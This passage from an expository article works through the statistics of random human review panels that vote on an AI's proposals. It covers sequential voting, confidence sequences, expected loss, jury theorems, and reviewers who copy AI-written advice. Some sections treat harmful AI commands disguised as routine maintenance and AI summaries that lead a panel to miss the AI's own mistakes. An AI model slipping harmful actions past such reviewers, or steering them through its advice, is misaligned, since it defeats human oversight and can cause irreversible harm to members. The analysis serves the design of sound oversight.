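For p = 0.6 and k = 8, the ratio is 1.5⁸, or about 25.6, so the failure probability is 1/26.6, or 3.8%. With a lead of seven, the failure probability is 5.5%, slightly too high to meet the 95% target.

The average number of votes follows from how fast the lead grows. Each vote moves the lead towards the majority by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. When the vote stops, the majority is k ahead with probability 1 − e and k behind with probability e, where e is the failure probability, so its average lead is k(1 − 2e). Dividing the distance by the speed gives

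average number of votes = k(1 − 2e) / (2p − 1)

For p = 0.6 and k = 8, the average is 8 × 0.925 / 0.2, or 37 votes. If opinion is evenly split (p = 0.5), the speed is zero and the formula doesn't apply. The average is then k², or 64 votes.

| Split in the population | Lead-by-8: wrong side wins | Lead-by-8: average votes | Fixed panel of 67: wrong side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–20 | under 0.01% | 13 | under 0.01% |
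| 70–30 | 0.1% | 20 | under 0.1% |
| 60–40 | 3.8% | 37 | 4.8% |
| 55–45 | 16.7% | 53 | 20.5% |
| 50–50 | no majority | 64 | no majority |

The organisers can run this rule without knowing the margin, and easy votes end quickly without anyone predicting which ones will be easy. But to choose the lead k, they still have to decide the smallest margin that matters. In the 55–45 row, 95% confidence requires a lead of 15, which takes 136 votes on average, compared with 269 for a fixed panel.

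The comparison with 67 slightly overstates the sequential panel's advantage. If the organisers count a fixed panel's votes one at a time, they can stop as soon as one side has 34, since the remaining votes can't change the outcome. On a 60–40 split, this happens after about 56 votes on average.

The number of votes needed also varies a lot from run to run. On a 60–40 split, the standard deviation is about 26 votes, and roughly one run in nine takes more than 67 votes, compared with about one in three when the population is tied. Organisers with a limited supply of reviewers need a cap, and should treat a run that reaches it as undecided.

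### Wald's test and the labelling trade

The lead-by-k rule is a special case of the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. After each vote, the test divides the probability of the votes so far if 60% of the population approved by their probability if 40% did. Each approval multiplies this ratio by 1.5 and each rejection divides it by 1.5, so the ratio depends only on the lead. A lead of eight approvals gives a ratio of 25.6 to one. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer votes on average.

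That result applies when the population is at one of the two splits that the test compares. If the split is closer, the test can need more votes than a fixed panel. For 99% confidence at 60–40, voting continues until one side leads by 12, which takes 59 votes on average, well below the fixed panel's 133. If the population is tied, the average is 144.

Companies that pay people to label data have used the rule for years, mostly without this theory. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of δ-margin Majority Voting for Quality Assurance*, supply it, including the link to Wald. (Their δ is the required lead, k, and their p is the average reviewer's competence.)

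They report that users of Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, used to criticise the rule because it treats a 7–2 result the same as a 6–1 result, since the lead is five in both. The marketplace eventually dropped the rule from its standard options. The critics are wrong if p is known, because the ratio above doesn't depend on how many votes were cast. But p usually isn't known, so a long contest suggests a closely divided population, in which the rule fails more often. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis used 39 workers' labels of 108 images to simulate votes with a required lead of two. The result was right in 84.3% of the votes that ended 2–0 and 79.6% of those that ended 4–2. Organisers should therefore publish the full count and not only the winner.

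In the same simulations, stopping at a lead of two votes was as accurate as a panel of five that stopped once its majority was certain, and it took 3.41 votes per image instead of 3.86. The saving was modest because there are few votes to save when the required lead is this small.

The rule also works when the votes come from a language model instead of people. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies it to a model's repeated answers at each step of a puzzle that takes more than a million moves, and the system made every move correctly.

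With human reviewers, the order of the votes has to be random. If the organisers invite 200 people at once and stop when the early replies show a lead of eight, they have sampled the people who answer fastest. They also need to hide the running count so that earlier votes don't influence later ones. In one of Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis's tests on artificial data, a lead of three should have produced the right answer 96.4% of the time, but the figure fell to 88.4% when each vote had a 30% chance of repeating the one before.

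Having reviewers vote one at a time is slow, but the organisers can ask them in batches. Neither side can be eight votes ahead before the eighth vote, so the first eight reviewers can work at the same time. If one side then leads by four, at least four more votes are needed to reach a lead of eight, so the next four reviewers can also work at the same time.

### Why nobody should keep checking a fixed-size test

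Repeating the fixed-size calculation after every vote, and stopping when it first shows 95% confidence, can raise the chance of a wrong result above 5%. The 5% limit covers one look at a sample whose size was chosen beforehand, and every further look is another chance to be wrong. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) calls this a well-known form of "p-hacking", the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result.

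Suppose the population is one vote away from a tie. After each vote, the organisers announce the leading side as the winner if a fair coin would give it at least that many votes no more than 5% of the time. The earliest result that passes is 5–0, which the wrong side gets 3.1% of the time. The next chance to announce a winner comes at 7–1, after eight votes. By then the organisers have announced the wrong side in 5.1% of cases, which is already over the 5% limit. This rises to 9.9% after 20 votes and 17.7% after 67.

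It keeps rising after that. In a tied population, the typical lead and the lead needed to pass the test both grow like √n. The law of the iterated logarithm, a classical theorem about random walks, shows that the actual lead will eventually exceed any fixed multiple of √n. Organisers who keep adding votes until a lead passes the test will therefore always find a winner, and in an almost tied population it will be the wrong one nearly half the time.

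### Confidence sequences

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each vote, with a probability of, say, 95% that all of them contain the true value. An ordinary confidence interval's guarantee holds only for a single sample size. With a confidence sequence, the organisers can check the results after every vote and stop whenever they like, for any reason.

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a formula that fits this case. Count an approval as +1 and a rejection as −1, so that the average of n votes is the lead as newspapers report it, twice the margin. The interval is then

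average ± 1.7 × √((ln ln(2n) + 0.72 × ln(10.4/δ)) / n)

The ln ln(2n) term widens the interval to account for repeated checks of the vote. It grows only from 1.3 at 20 votes to 2.3 at 10,000. The organisers announce a winner once the interval no longer includes zero. With δ = 0.05, this typically takes about 43 votes on an 80–20 split, 415 on a 60–40 split and 1,700 on a 55–45 split.

Those numbers are much larger than the lead-by-8 averages because the confidence sequence keeps the error below 5% at every margin, even a single vote, while lead-by-8 does so only down to about 60–40. Howard and colleagues advise against this formula unless a simple expression is essential. Their better versions give intervals at most twice as wide as an ordinary one, which still means up to four times as many votes for the same width.

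The organisers can also use the intervals to decide when to give up. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022), which is about business experiments, suggests stopping when the interval excludes zero or is so narrow around zero that any remaining difference wouldn't matter in practice. For a minimum relevant margin of 0.10, the organisers would report a result as too close to matter once the whole interval lay between −0.2 and 0.2. By the formula above, this would typically take roughly 415 votes if the population were tied.

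An ordinary confidence sequence allows for an unlimited number of votes, but every real panel has a maximum. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) gets narrower intervals by allowing repeated looks only between a starting size and a maximum chosen in advance, which suits a review panel well. Its guarantee is approximate and holds for large samples, so it doesn't help with the first dozen votes.

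### How election audits handle the problem

Election officials face a similar question after the count. Voting machines and the people who run them make mistakes, so officials can use a *risk-limiting audit*, which checks a random sample of paper ballots to see whether the announced winner won. The risk limit is the highest accepted chance that the audit confirms a wrong result. If the sample isn't convincing, officials count all the ballots by hand. Dey and Narahari note that the sample size depends critically on the margin.

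In a *ballot-polling* audit, officials draw ballots and read them. One common method is a version of Wald's test that uses the reported result as its guess. Suppose the machines reported 60–40. The auditors start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for each ballot for the reported winner and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for each ballot for the loser, and they confirm the result if the score reaches 20.

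If the election was really a tie, the two multipliers are equally likely and average exactly 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. In such a game, the chance of ever turning 1 into 20 is at most one in 20. If the reported winner actually lost, that chance is even smaller. The 5% risk limit therefore holds no matter how often the auditors check the score, and even if the reported margin is wrong.

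Assuming the wrong margin only makes the audit longer, though sometimes much longer. An audit that assumes a 60–40 split takes about 150 ballots on average if that split is correct. If the true split is 55–45, the gains and losses in the audit's score almost exactly cancel, and the audit will often end in a full hand count.

A panel has no reported result to start from, but its organisers can guess the margin and keep one score for each side. If they guess 60–40 and are right, they would need about 150 votes on average, compared with 268 for the fixed panel with an undecided zone. Both methods would give the same protection against announcing the wrong side in a near tie. Guessing too small a margin is safer than guessing too large a one.

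### How close real votes are

How much a sequential panel saves depends on how many votes are lopsided. The best evidence comes from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups that manage shared funds and software by voting on proposals. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs. The winning option got 94% of the voting power on average, with a median of 99%, and it got more than 98% in three quarters of the proposals. It got 60% or less in only 156 proposals, fewer than one in 20. In some of those it got less than half, so those votes didn't split cleanly between two options.

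These votes are weighted by the number of tokens each voter holds, and a few large holders often dominate, so 99% of the tokens could back one option even if the voters were divided. In the same data, though, individual voters usually seem to have agreed too. Capponi and colleagues also measured what share of individual voters agreed with an AI system's choice on each proposal. On three quarters of the proposals at least 90% did, so at least 90% of the voters had picked the same option.

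If a population's opinions were spread like the token votes, a lead-by-8 panel would need an average of between eight and nine votes for most proposals. Even if every proposal with a majority between 60% and 98% were split 60–40, the panel would need about 17 votes on average across all proposals, compared with 67 for a fixed panel.

Votes may be closer elsewhere, for two reasons. Turnout in these organisations is often well below 10% of eligible members, and those who vote may agree with each other more than those who don't. Members also discuss proposals in public before the vote, so authors can fix or withdraw unpopular ones. Proposals that an AI sends straight to a panel don't get this discussion.

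A theoretical result by Xia, which Bhattacharyya and Dey cite, suggests that if voters choose independently and at random from the same distribution, the margin is almost always either a fixed share of the population or only about √N votes. In a cooperative of 10,000 whose members are each equally likely to vote either way, the winning side would typically be about 40 votes above half, a margin of 0.004. A fixed panel would need about 8,000 of the 10,000 members to identify that majority with 95% confidence. For such votes, it makes sense to cap the panel's size and allow an undecided result. The cooperative can set the cap after a few dozen proposals, once it has a record of how its members split.

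## How much is lost when a panel gets a close vote wrong?

A panel of 15 picks the wrong side about 47% of the time on a 51–49 split, but only about 0.4% of the time on an 80–20 split. Small panels therefore make most of their mistakes on close votes, where either outcome disappoints almost the same number of people. If 5,100 of the cooperative's 10,000 members favour a proposal and the panel rejects it, the decision disappoints 5,100 people instead of 4,900, a difference of 200. Organisers can manage with far fewer reviewers if they want to limit that difference rather than how often the panel and the population disagree.

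### The expected loss

A panel that matches the population disappoints a share 1 − p of the members, and one that doesn't match disappoints a share p. The difference is 2p − 1, or twice the margin. The *expected loss* is this difference multiplied by the chance of a mismatch, which the Hoeffding bound limits:

expected loss ≤ 2 × margin × exp(−2n × margin²)

As the margin grows, a mistake disappoints more people but becomes less likely. The right-hand side stops rising when 4n × margin² = 1, so the worst margin is 1/(2√n). Putting that back into the formula gives

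largest expected loss ≤ e^(−1/2) / √n ≈ 0.61/√n

This is 0.20 for a panel of nine, at a split of about 67–33, and 0.06 for a panel of 100, at 55–45.

The bound is even looser here than it was for panel sizes. Replacing it with the normal approximation gives about 0.17/√n, or 0.057 for nine reviewers and 0.017 for 100. For a panel of 15, the exact figures are:

| Split in the population | Chance of the wrong side winning | Extra people disappointed if it does, per 100 | Expected loss, per 100 |
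|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 46.9% | 2 | 0.9 |
| 55–45 | 34.7% | 10 | 3.5 |
| 60–40 | 21.3% | 20 | 4.3 |
| 70–30 | 5.0% | 40 | 2.0 |
| 80–20 | 0.4% | 60 | 0.3 |

A fixed panel can keep the expected loss small at every split, although none can guarantee 95% confidence at every split. The organisers can therefore choose the panel's size without knowing the margin. Eleven reviewers are enough to keep the expected loss below five people in 100. Keeping it below two in 100 takes about 70 reviewers, and below one in 100 about 290.

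These figures are averages over many possible lotteries. When the population splits 60–40, a panel of 15 causes no extra disappointment about 79% of the time and disappoints an extra fifth of the population the other 21%.

Some medical statisticians size clinical trials in the same way. They call the expected loss *regret*. For a choice between two treatments, *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes regret as the probability of choosing the worse one times the welfare lost by doing so. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, calculated how many patients a trial needs to keep the expected success rate within five percentage points of the better treatment's, whatever the true rates are. Six patients per treatment are enough if doctors adopt whichever treatment had more successes.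 If they adopt the new treatment only when it passes a conventional 5% significance test, the trial needs 138 per treatment, because a new treatment that is better often fails the test.

A panel with an undecided zone has the same weakness if undecided proposals lapse. Suppose 67 reviewers vote and a proposal needs 41 approvals, the threshold that limited wrong announcements to 5%. A proposal that 60% of the population supports then fails 53% of the time. The expected loss is 10.6 people in 100, compared with 1.0 if the same panel decides by simple majority. The higher threshold makes sense only if a wrong approval does more damage than a wrong rejection.

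### One committee, many issues

Meir and colleagues extend the argument to a committee that decides a series of yes/no issues. They define the *social cost* as the number of issues decided against each person's wishes, summed over the population. They measure a committee by the worst-case ratio of its expected social cost to the lowest possible social cost, which would result if the whole population voted on each issue.

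For a random committee of n people, the ratio is at most 1 + 3.64/√n, whatever the members' preferences. This bound holds for any number of issues because the ratio for a series of issues can't be higher than the ratio for the worst single issue in it.

The case of three members shows where the ratio comes from. If a share q of a large population is in the minority, the committee sides with it with probability q²(3 − 2q). This raises the disappointed share from q to an average of q + q²(3 − 2q)(1 − 2q), so the ratio is

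1 + q(3 − 2q)(1 − 2q)

For a committee of three, the ratio of people disappointed by the committee's vote to people disappointed by a vote of the whole population is largest when the minority share q is about 0.226. At that split, the committee disappoints 29.7 people in 100 on average and the whole-population vote disappoints 22.6, a ratio of 1.316. The general bound on this ratio is very loose for small committees. With 15 members, the bound is 1.94, but the exact worst case is about 1.11.

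A ratio can also make a trivial loss look serious. If one randomly chosen person decides everything, the worst ratio is almost 2, which occurs when a single member disagrees with everyone else. In a population of 10,000, the expected number of disappointed people then rises only from one to about two.

Giving more weight to committee members whose views resemble those of many other people works extremely well on a single issue, because even one committee member who supports the majority would carry the weight of the whole majority. But Meir and colleagues show that over many issues, this weighting can leave the ratio at 9/8 or more, no matter how large the committee is. The member whose views are closest to a person's overall may still disagree with that person on particular issues, and a few members can collect most of the weight.

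### When each review has a cost

Reviewing takes time, so the organisers can choose the panel size that minimises the cost of reviewing plus the cost of mistakes. Let c be the burden of one review, measured against the disappointment of one member. At the worst split, the total is

0.17 × N/√n + c × n

and it is smallest when n = (0.085 × N/c)^(2/3). If a review is as much of a burden as an unwelcome decision (c = 1), the best panel has about 19 people for a population of 1,000, 90 for 10,000 and 1,900 for a million. Meir and colleagues derive the same two-thirds power.

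As shown earlier, a town and a country need panels of the same size to have the same chance of a mismatch. But a mismatch in the country disappoints more people, while a review costs the same, so it is worth paying for more reviews there. For the same reason, if each disappointed member loses eight times as much, the best panel is four times as large.

The two-thirds power rule also assumes that the organiser plans for the worst split. If every split from 50–50 to 100–0 is equally likely, the expected loss averages only about 1/(4n), and the best size becomes √(N/(4c)), or 50 people for a population of 10,000. *The Optimal Size of an Epistemic Congress* (Revel, Lin and Halpern, 2021) describes a similar square-root result by Auriol and Gary-Bobo, who also assumed random representatives and no prior knowledge of preferences. An older theory of parliaments, based on the time members spend talking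 to constituents and to each other, put the best size at the cube root of the population. The paper's own model, in which the most competent voters look for a correct answer and voting is free, gives a fixed fraction of the population. These rules differ in what they count as costs and mistakes, so an organiser should check both before using one.

### Choosing among several options

An AI might offer ten sites for a park instead of one. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) uses the distance model from the earlier park example, in which an option is worse for a person the farther they are from it. The panel chooses the option with the smallest total distance to its own members. The *distortion* of a selection method is the worst-case ratio of the whole population's expected total distance from the panel's choice to its total distance from the best option. A distortion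 of 1 would mean that nothing is lost.

The term "distortion" comes from research on voting rules, where it measures how much is lost because ballots show which option people prefer but not how strongly. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), a survey of that research, traces the term to a 2006 paper by Procaccia and Rosenschein.

If everyone has the same chance of selection, the distortion is at most 3 − 2n/N, even for a panel of one. The size a uniformly random panel needs to bring distortion down to 1 + ε grows as ln(m/ε)/ε², where m is the number of options, so adding options increases it only slowly. With the constants in the proof, a distortion of 1.1 requires about 10,000 people for two options and 15,000 for a hundred. Those constants are far too large to use for planning. In simulations on survey data from 2,498 Austrians and 32,561 Americans, with the respondents as the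 options, average distortion fell quickly towards 1 as panels grew from one to 40 people.

Giving each person an equal chance of serving doesn't guarantee a distortion close to 1. Suppose half the population lives at each end of a road, and a coin toss decides which end supplies the whole panel. Everyone has a 50% chance of serving, and the panel contains half the population, but the distortion can be almost 2. The lottery has to mix people from both ends, just as it had to draw individuals rather than whole teams.

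Even a uniform lottery can produce a terrible panel. If 15 of the 10,000 members want one option and the other 9,985 want the alternative, a lottery for a 15-person panel could pick exactly those 15. Their choice would leave 9,985 members without the option they want, about 666 times as many as the best choice would. The chance of drawing that panel is less than one in 10⁴⁷. More generally, Brustle and colleagues show that when a panel chooses a location, the chance of a result much worse than the best one shrinks exponentially as the panel grows.

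Organisers who want a guarantee for every possible draw can use Fair Greedy Capture, a method that Caragiannis and colleagues analyse. It sorts people into groups of about N/n similar members and draws one person from each. Panels of three or more then never choose an option more than 127 times as bad as the best one. In the simulations, the method also produced fewer bad panels than a uniform lottery. But it needs data on how similar people are, and for a yes/no vote in the cooperative, the protection hardly justifies collecting that data.

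Caragiannis and colleagues also assume the panel finds the best option for its own members. Brustle and colleagues object that a real panel may run out of time or that some members may misstate their preferences to get their way.

### When some people have more to lose

The case for small panels counts every disappointed person equally, but this assumption can be relaxed. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023) proves that with two options, majority rule gives the highest expected welfare whenever everyone's stakes are drawn independently from the same distribution. Some members may therefore care much more than others, as long as the strong feelings aren't concentrated on one side.

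With many proposals they are. Suppose 5,500 members would each gain one unit from a change and the other 4,500 would each lose ten. Rejecting the change costs the members 5,500 units in lost gains, and approving it costs them 45,000. The population majority favours approval, so a more accurate panel does more damage:

| Who votes | Chance of approval | Expected cost to members |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of 15 | 65% | about 31,000 |
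| Panel of 269 | 95% | about 43,000 |
| All 10,000 members | 100% | 45,000 |

A panel of 15 that rejects this change saves the members 39,500 units, though the earlier measure counts the rejection as a mistake that disappoints an extra ten people in 100. The majority can be wrong even when the harm to the minority is less severe. On a 55–45 split, approval does more harm than good once each opponent loses more than 1.22 times what each supporter gains.

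No rule based only on yes and no votes can avoid this problem. *Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions* (2026) shows this with two voters who want different things. If one of them cares x times as much as the other and the votes don't show which, the rule can pick the option that does x times as much harm as the better one, and x has no upper limit. Asking people how strongly they feel helps, and *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (2019) shows that giving strong preferences more weight lowers the distortion. The organisers could also require more than a simple majority for proposals that might seriously harm a minority.

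### When one mistake outweighs many good decisions

The 0.17/√n result also depends on a limit to how much each person can lose. *How Much to Experiment?* (Kawato and Sakaguchi, 2026) shows how much such a limit matters when two treatments are tested on part of a population and the rest get the better one. Without a limit on how much better one treatment can be, the worst-case loss is infinite for every sample size. In an example with 500 people, the best test includes 100 people if the treatments differ by at most one unit, but only 24 if they can differ by up to ten.

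Suppose the cooperative's AI proposes 1,000 changes. Of these, 990 are worth $100 each and pass easily, gaining $99,000 in total. The other ten would each do $50,000 of damage, but the danger is hard to see, so only 55% of members would reject them. A panel of 15 approves each harmful change 35% of the time. The expected loss per harmful change is 3.5 extra disappointed people in every 100, or about $17,000 in money. For all ten, the expected damage is about $173,000, which is more than the gain from the other 990. A panel of 269 reduces it to about $25,000. The larger panel is worth having for the close votes that the earlier argument treated as unimportant, because the closeness of a vote is a poor guide to how much damage a mistake would do.

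The loss also depends on whether the decision can be undone. If a panel wrongly approves a new layout for the members' website, the members live with it until somebody proposes changing it back, but if it wrongly approves deleting the only copy of the customer records, no later vote can restore them. A panel of 11 to 15 is a reasonable choice for the layout, but the argument from close votes doesn't support using one for the deletion.

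Total cost is also only one way to judge a result. Caragiannis and colleagues note that one could instead minimise the cost to whoever is worst off, and a panel chosen to keep the average loss small does not guarantee that this cost will be small.

All of these measures take the members' wishes as the standard. If most members would approve the command that deletes the customer database, then by these measures a panel that rejects it has made a mistake, even though it saved the database. For such a command, the important quantity is each reviewer's chance of noticing the danger.

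## Is the majority's decision likely to be correct?

When a proposal has a correct answer, a panel's majority vote is more reliable than its individual reviewers only if they are right more often than wrong. If reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, the panel's accuracy also has a limit that adding more of them can't raise. Neither problem affects how well a random panel matches the population it is drawn from.

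### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem assumes that every reviewer has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the votes are independent, meaning that whether one reviewer is right doesn't affect the chance that another is. Under these assumptions, the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as an odd-sized panel grows. If each reviewer's chance of being right is instead below one half, the chance of a correct majority approaches zero.

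| Panel size | Correct majority, competence 0.6 | Correct majority, competence 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 21.3% |
| 67 | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| 151 | 99.4% | 0.6% |

These figures are the same as the earlier ones for matching a population, with competence in place of the majority share. So if 60% of the cooperative's members would wrongly approve a harmful command, a random panel of 67 approves it 95% of the time, because the panel usually decides as most members would.

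Real reviewers differ in competence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding people who are less competent than the existing members can make a panel worse, but this problem disappears if the whole larger panel is drawn anew and anonymously. Each reviewer drawn by lottery is right with a probability equal to the population's average competence, so only the average matters.

Voters' average competence can easily be too low for the majority to be likely to decide correctly. *A Mathematical Model For Optimal Decisions In A Representative Democracy* (Magdon-Ismail and Xia, 2018) gives the example of voters whose competence is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.99. The average is 0.495, just short of one half. A random panel of 15 would be right about 48% of the time, and all 10,000 voters together only about 16%.

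People who are good judges in general can still do worse than a coin toss on particular kinds of case. The encyclopedia's example is a trial in which the witnesses seem honest but are lying. A harmful command that looks like routine maintenance can mislead reviewers in the same way. A reviewer who approves everything can have a high competence across all proposals but a competence of zero on the bad ones. The relevant figure for bad proposals is the *detection rate*, the share of them that one reviewer rejects. It was below one half for the paid testers who approved most of Anthropic's dangerous commands.

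### When reviewers make the same mistakes

A secret ballot stops reviewers from copying each other's votes, but it doesn't make the votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several kinds of common cause that link them: shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions such as a noisy or overheated room. If one reviewer gets a case wrong, the shared evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

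The correlation, ρ (rho), between two reviewers' results is 0 if the reviewers are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The *effective panel size* is the number of independent reviewers whose average vote would be as precise as the correlated panel's.

To derive it, score each vote 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. A single score has variance v = competence × (1 − competence). The variance of the sum of n scores is the n individual variances plus a covariance of ρv for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of reviewers. Dividing by n² gives

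variance of the average = (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For m independent reviewers, the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective panel size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 15 reviewers and a correlation of 0.1 between their votes, the panel's effective size is 15/(1 + 14 × 0.1), or about six independent reviewers. Adding reviewers raises the effective size toward a limit of one divided by the correlation, which is 10 in this example.

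| Panel size | Effective size, ρ = 0.01 | Effective size, ρ = 0.1 | Effective size, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13.2 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| 67 | 40.4 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| 269 | 73.1 | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| Ceiling | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

At a correlation of 0.1, increasing the panel from 15 reviewers to 269 adds the equivalent of between three and four independent people. Correlations among AI reviewers can be higher. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites an audit in which the votes of nine leading AI models, acting as judges, were equivalent to only about two independent votes. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

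As in the earlier newsletter example, the guarantee that a panel matches its population requires only a random draw, so none of this affects it. The panel of 67 still counts as 67 people when estimating what the members would decide, even if it counts as only nine when judging whether they are right.

Organisers can get past the ceiling by giving reviewers separate evidence instead of asking more people to interpret the same evidence. The encyclopedia describes doctors who each run their own test on one patient. In the cooperative, one reviewer could run the command on a copy of the database while another reads the code and a third checks whether the backups work. But separate tests can still share a cause of error. A patient's physiology might distort every test for a virus, and every trial run might use the same outdated copy of the database.

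### What the effective size leaves out

The formula describes how much the average vote varies, but the decision depends on whether that average falls below one half. Two panels with the same competence and correlation can therefore differ in how often the majority is right.

Sasahara and colleagues construct a panel of three in which all three members are right 50% of the time, exactly two are right 30% of the time, and none is right the other 20%. Each member is right 70% of the time, and the correlation between members is about 0.52, so the panel's effective size is about 1.5. Yet the majority is right 80% of the time, compared with 78.4% for three equally accurate independent members, because this panel never has just one correct member who is outvoted by the other two.

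Correlation can also reduce the majority's accuracy by more than the effective size suggests. Political theorists often model correlation with an *opinion leader*, someone outside the panel. Each reviewer copies the leader's view with a fixed probability and otherwise uses their own judgement. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) converts this copying probability into a correlation. If the leader is as competent as the reviewers, the correlation is the copying probability squared, because two votes are linked only when both reviewers copy, and then they are identical.

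Suppose the leader and the reviewers are each right 70% of the time, and each reviewer copies the leader's vote with probability 0.316, which gives a correlation of 0.1. When the leader is wrong, a reviewer votes correctly only if they don't copy and their own judgment is right. The probability of this is 0.684 × 0.7 = 0.479, which is below one half, so a larger panel is more likely to make the same mistake as the leader.

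| Panel size | Effective size | Correct majority with the opinion leader | Correct majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 15 | 6.3 | 83% | 95% |
| 67 | 8.8 | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 269 | 9.7 | 77% | over 99.9% |
| No limit | 10 | 70% | 100% |

As the panel grows, its effective size keeps rising towards ten, and ten independent reviewers would be right about 90% of the time. But the real panel is most accurate with about 15 to 17 reviewers. Beyond that, its accuracy falls until it is no better than the leader alone.

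This decline begins when the copying probability exceeds 1 − 1/(2 × competence), which is 29% for reviewers with a competence of 0.7 and 17% for those with 0.6. The corresponding correlations are 0.08 and 0.03, and Karge's general formula gives the same values. Below these thresholds, the majority's decision still becomes almost certain to be correct as the panel grows, although the formula for effective size gives the same kind of ceiling above and below them.

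### Reviewers who all read the same AI advice

An AI-written summary that every reviewer reads, or a recommendation attached to the proposal, can act as an opinion leader. Karge also covers the case where this advice is much more accurate than the reviewers. If each reviewer copies the leader with probability π and the leader is correct with probability a, the covariance between two votes is π² × a × (1 − a), whatever the reviewers' own competence. This covariance shrinks as the leader becomes more accurate.

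The correlation between reviewers can therefore be low even when they often copy the AI's advice. Suppose the advice is right 99% of the time, the reviewers are right 70% of the time without it, and each copies it with probability 0.6. The correlation is only 0.03, so a panel of 15 has an effective size of about ten. The advice raises the panel's overall accuracy from 95% to 99%. But when the advice is wrong, each reviewer is right with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the majority is right only 3% of the time. A panel without advice would get 95% of those cases right, if the reviewers' own judgement is as good on them as on other cases.

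This trade suits a panel that only has to be right as often as possible, but a panel meant to catch the AI's mistakes would now miss nearly all the mistakes in the advice. When the same AI wrote both the proposal and the summary, a mistake in one is also likely to appear in the other.

*When AI Influence Helps or Hurts*, by Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, calculates a guaranteed minimum probability that a panel advised by an AI picks the right option. In its model, each reviewer privately makes a first choice. The AI then shows everyone its own choice, and each reviewer either switches to it, with a fixed probability, or keeps the first choice. The option with the most votes wins. In an example with 50 reviewers and three options, each reviewer's first choice is 30 percentage points more likely to be the right option than either wrong one. Without advice, the right option wins at least 78.9%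 of the time. If the AI is right 80% of the time and reviewers switch to its choice 5% of the time, that minimum rises to 82.7%.

The guaranteed chance that the majority is correct falls sharply when the AI's advice is unreliable. *First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation*, a companion paper by Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, keeps the same panel but assumes an AI that is right 20% of the time and that people copy 10% of the time. The guarantee drops to 15.9%. Much of that drop comes from the paper's cruder bound, which falls as people copy the AI more, even if the AI is always right. The sharper bound from *When AI Influence Helps or Hurts* gives about 47% for the same case, if the AI's mistakes are split evenly between the wrong options.

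These figures are theoretical lower limits, not forecasts or measurements of real people. In the example with good advice, if the two wrong options are equally popular, the right option would win about 99% of the time with or without the advice. The model is more useful for showing that organisers need to find out how accurate the advice is and how often people copy it.

The panel's organisers can estimate the copying rate by having reviewers vote before they see the advice and again afterwards. This order also reduces *anchoring*, in which the first suggestion a person sees pulls their judgement towards it. If the advice comes with the proposal, it may influence even the first vote, leaving no independent vote for comparison.

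Copying also makes a unanimous vote weaker evidence that the decision is correct. Sasahara and colleagues simulated 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time, on 400,000 made-up questions. Each adviser had a hidden score, partly shared with the others, and was counted as right if the score fell below a cut-off. If the advisers were independent, all 14 would be wrong about five times in 100 million. When the correlation between the hidden scores was 0.2, which makes the correlation between the votes about 0.12, all 14 were wrong about five times in 10,000. When the correlation between the hidden scores was 0.5, all 14 were wrong about 150 times in 10,000.

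The simulation was of AI advisers, but the arithmetic is the same for human reviewers with the same correlations. The simulation's results depend on the assumed pattern of shared error, so the factor of 10,000 is an illustration, not an estimate for any real panel. Still, organisers shouldn't treat a 14–0 vote as near-proof unless they have some reason to think the reviewers reached their views separately.

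### Easy and hard proposals

Even if reviewers don't copy each other, small panels can be more accurate than large ones when most proposals are easy and a few are hard enough to mislead the typical reviewer. *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, by Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, uses simulations and mathematical analysis to show that moderate-sized groups are often the most accurate over a realistic range of tasks. An article by the Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, puts the best size at around five to seven randomly selected members.

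Suppose 80% of proposals are easy and 20% are hard. Each reviewer has a 0.9 probability of voting correctly on an easy proposal and a 0.3 probability on a hard one, and reviewers vote independently on each proposal.

| Panel size | Correct on easy proposals | Correct on hard proposals | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 78.0% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 16.3% | 82.6% |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 5.0% | 81.0% |
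| 67 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 80.0% |

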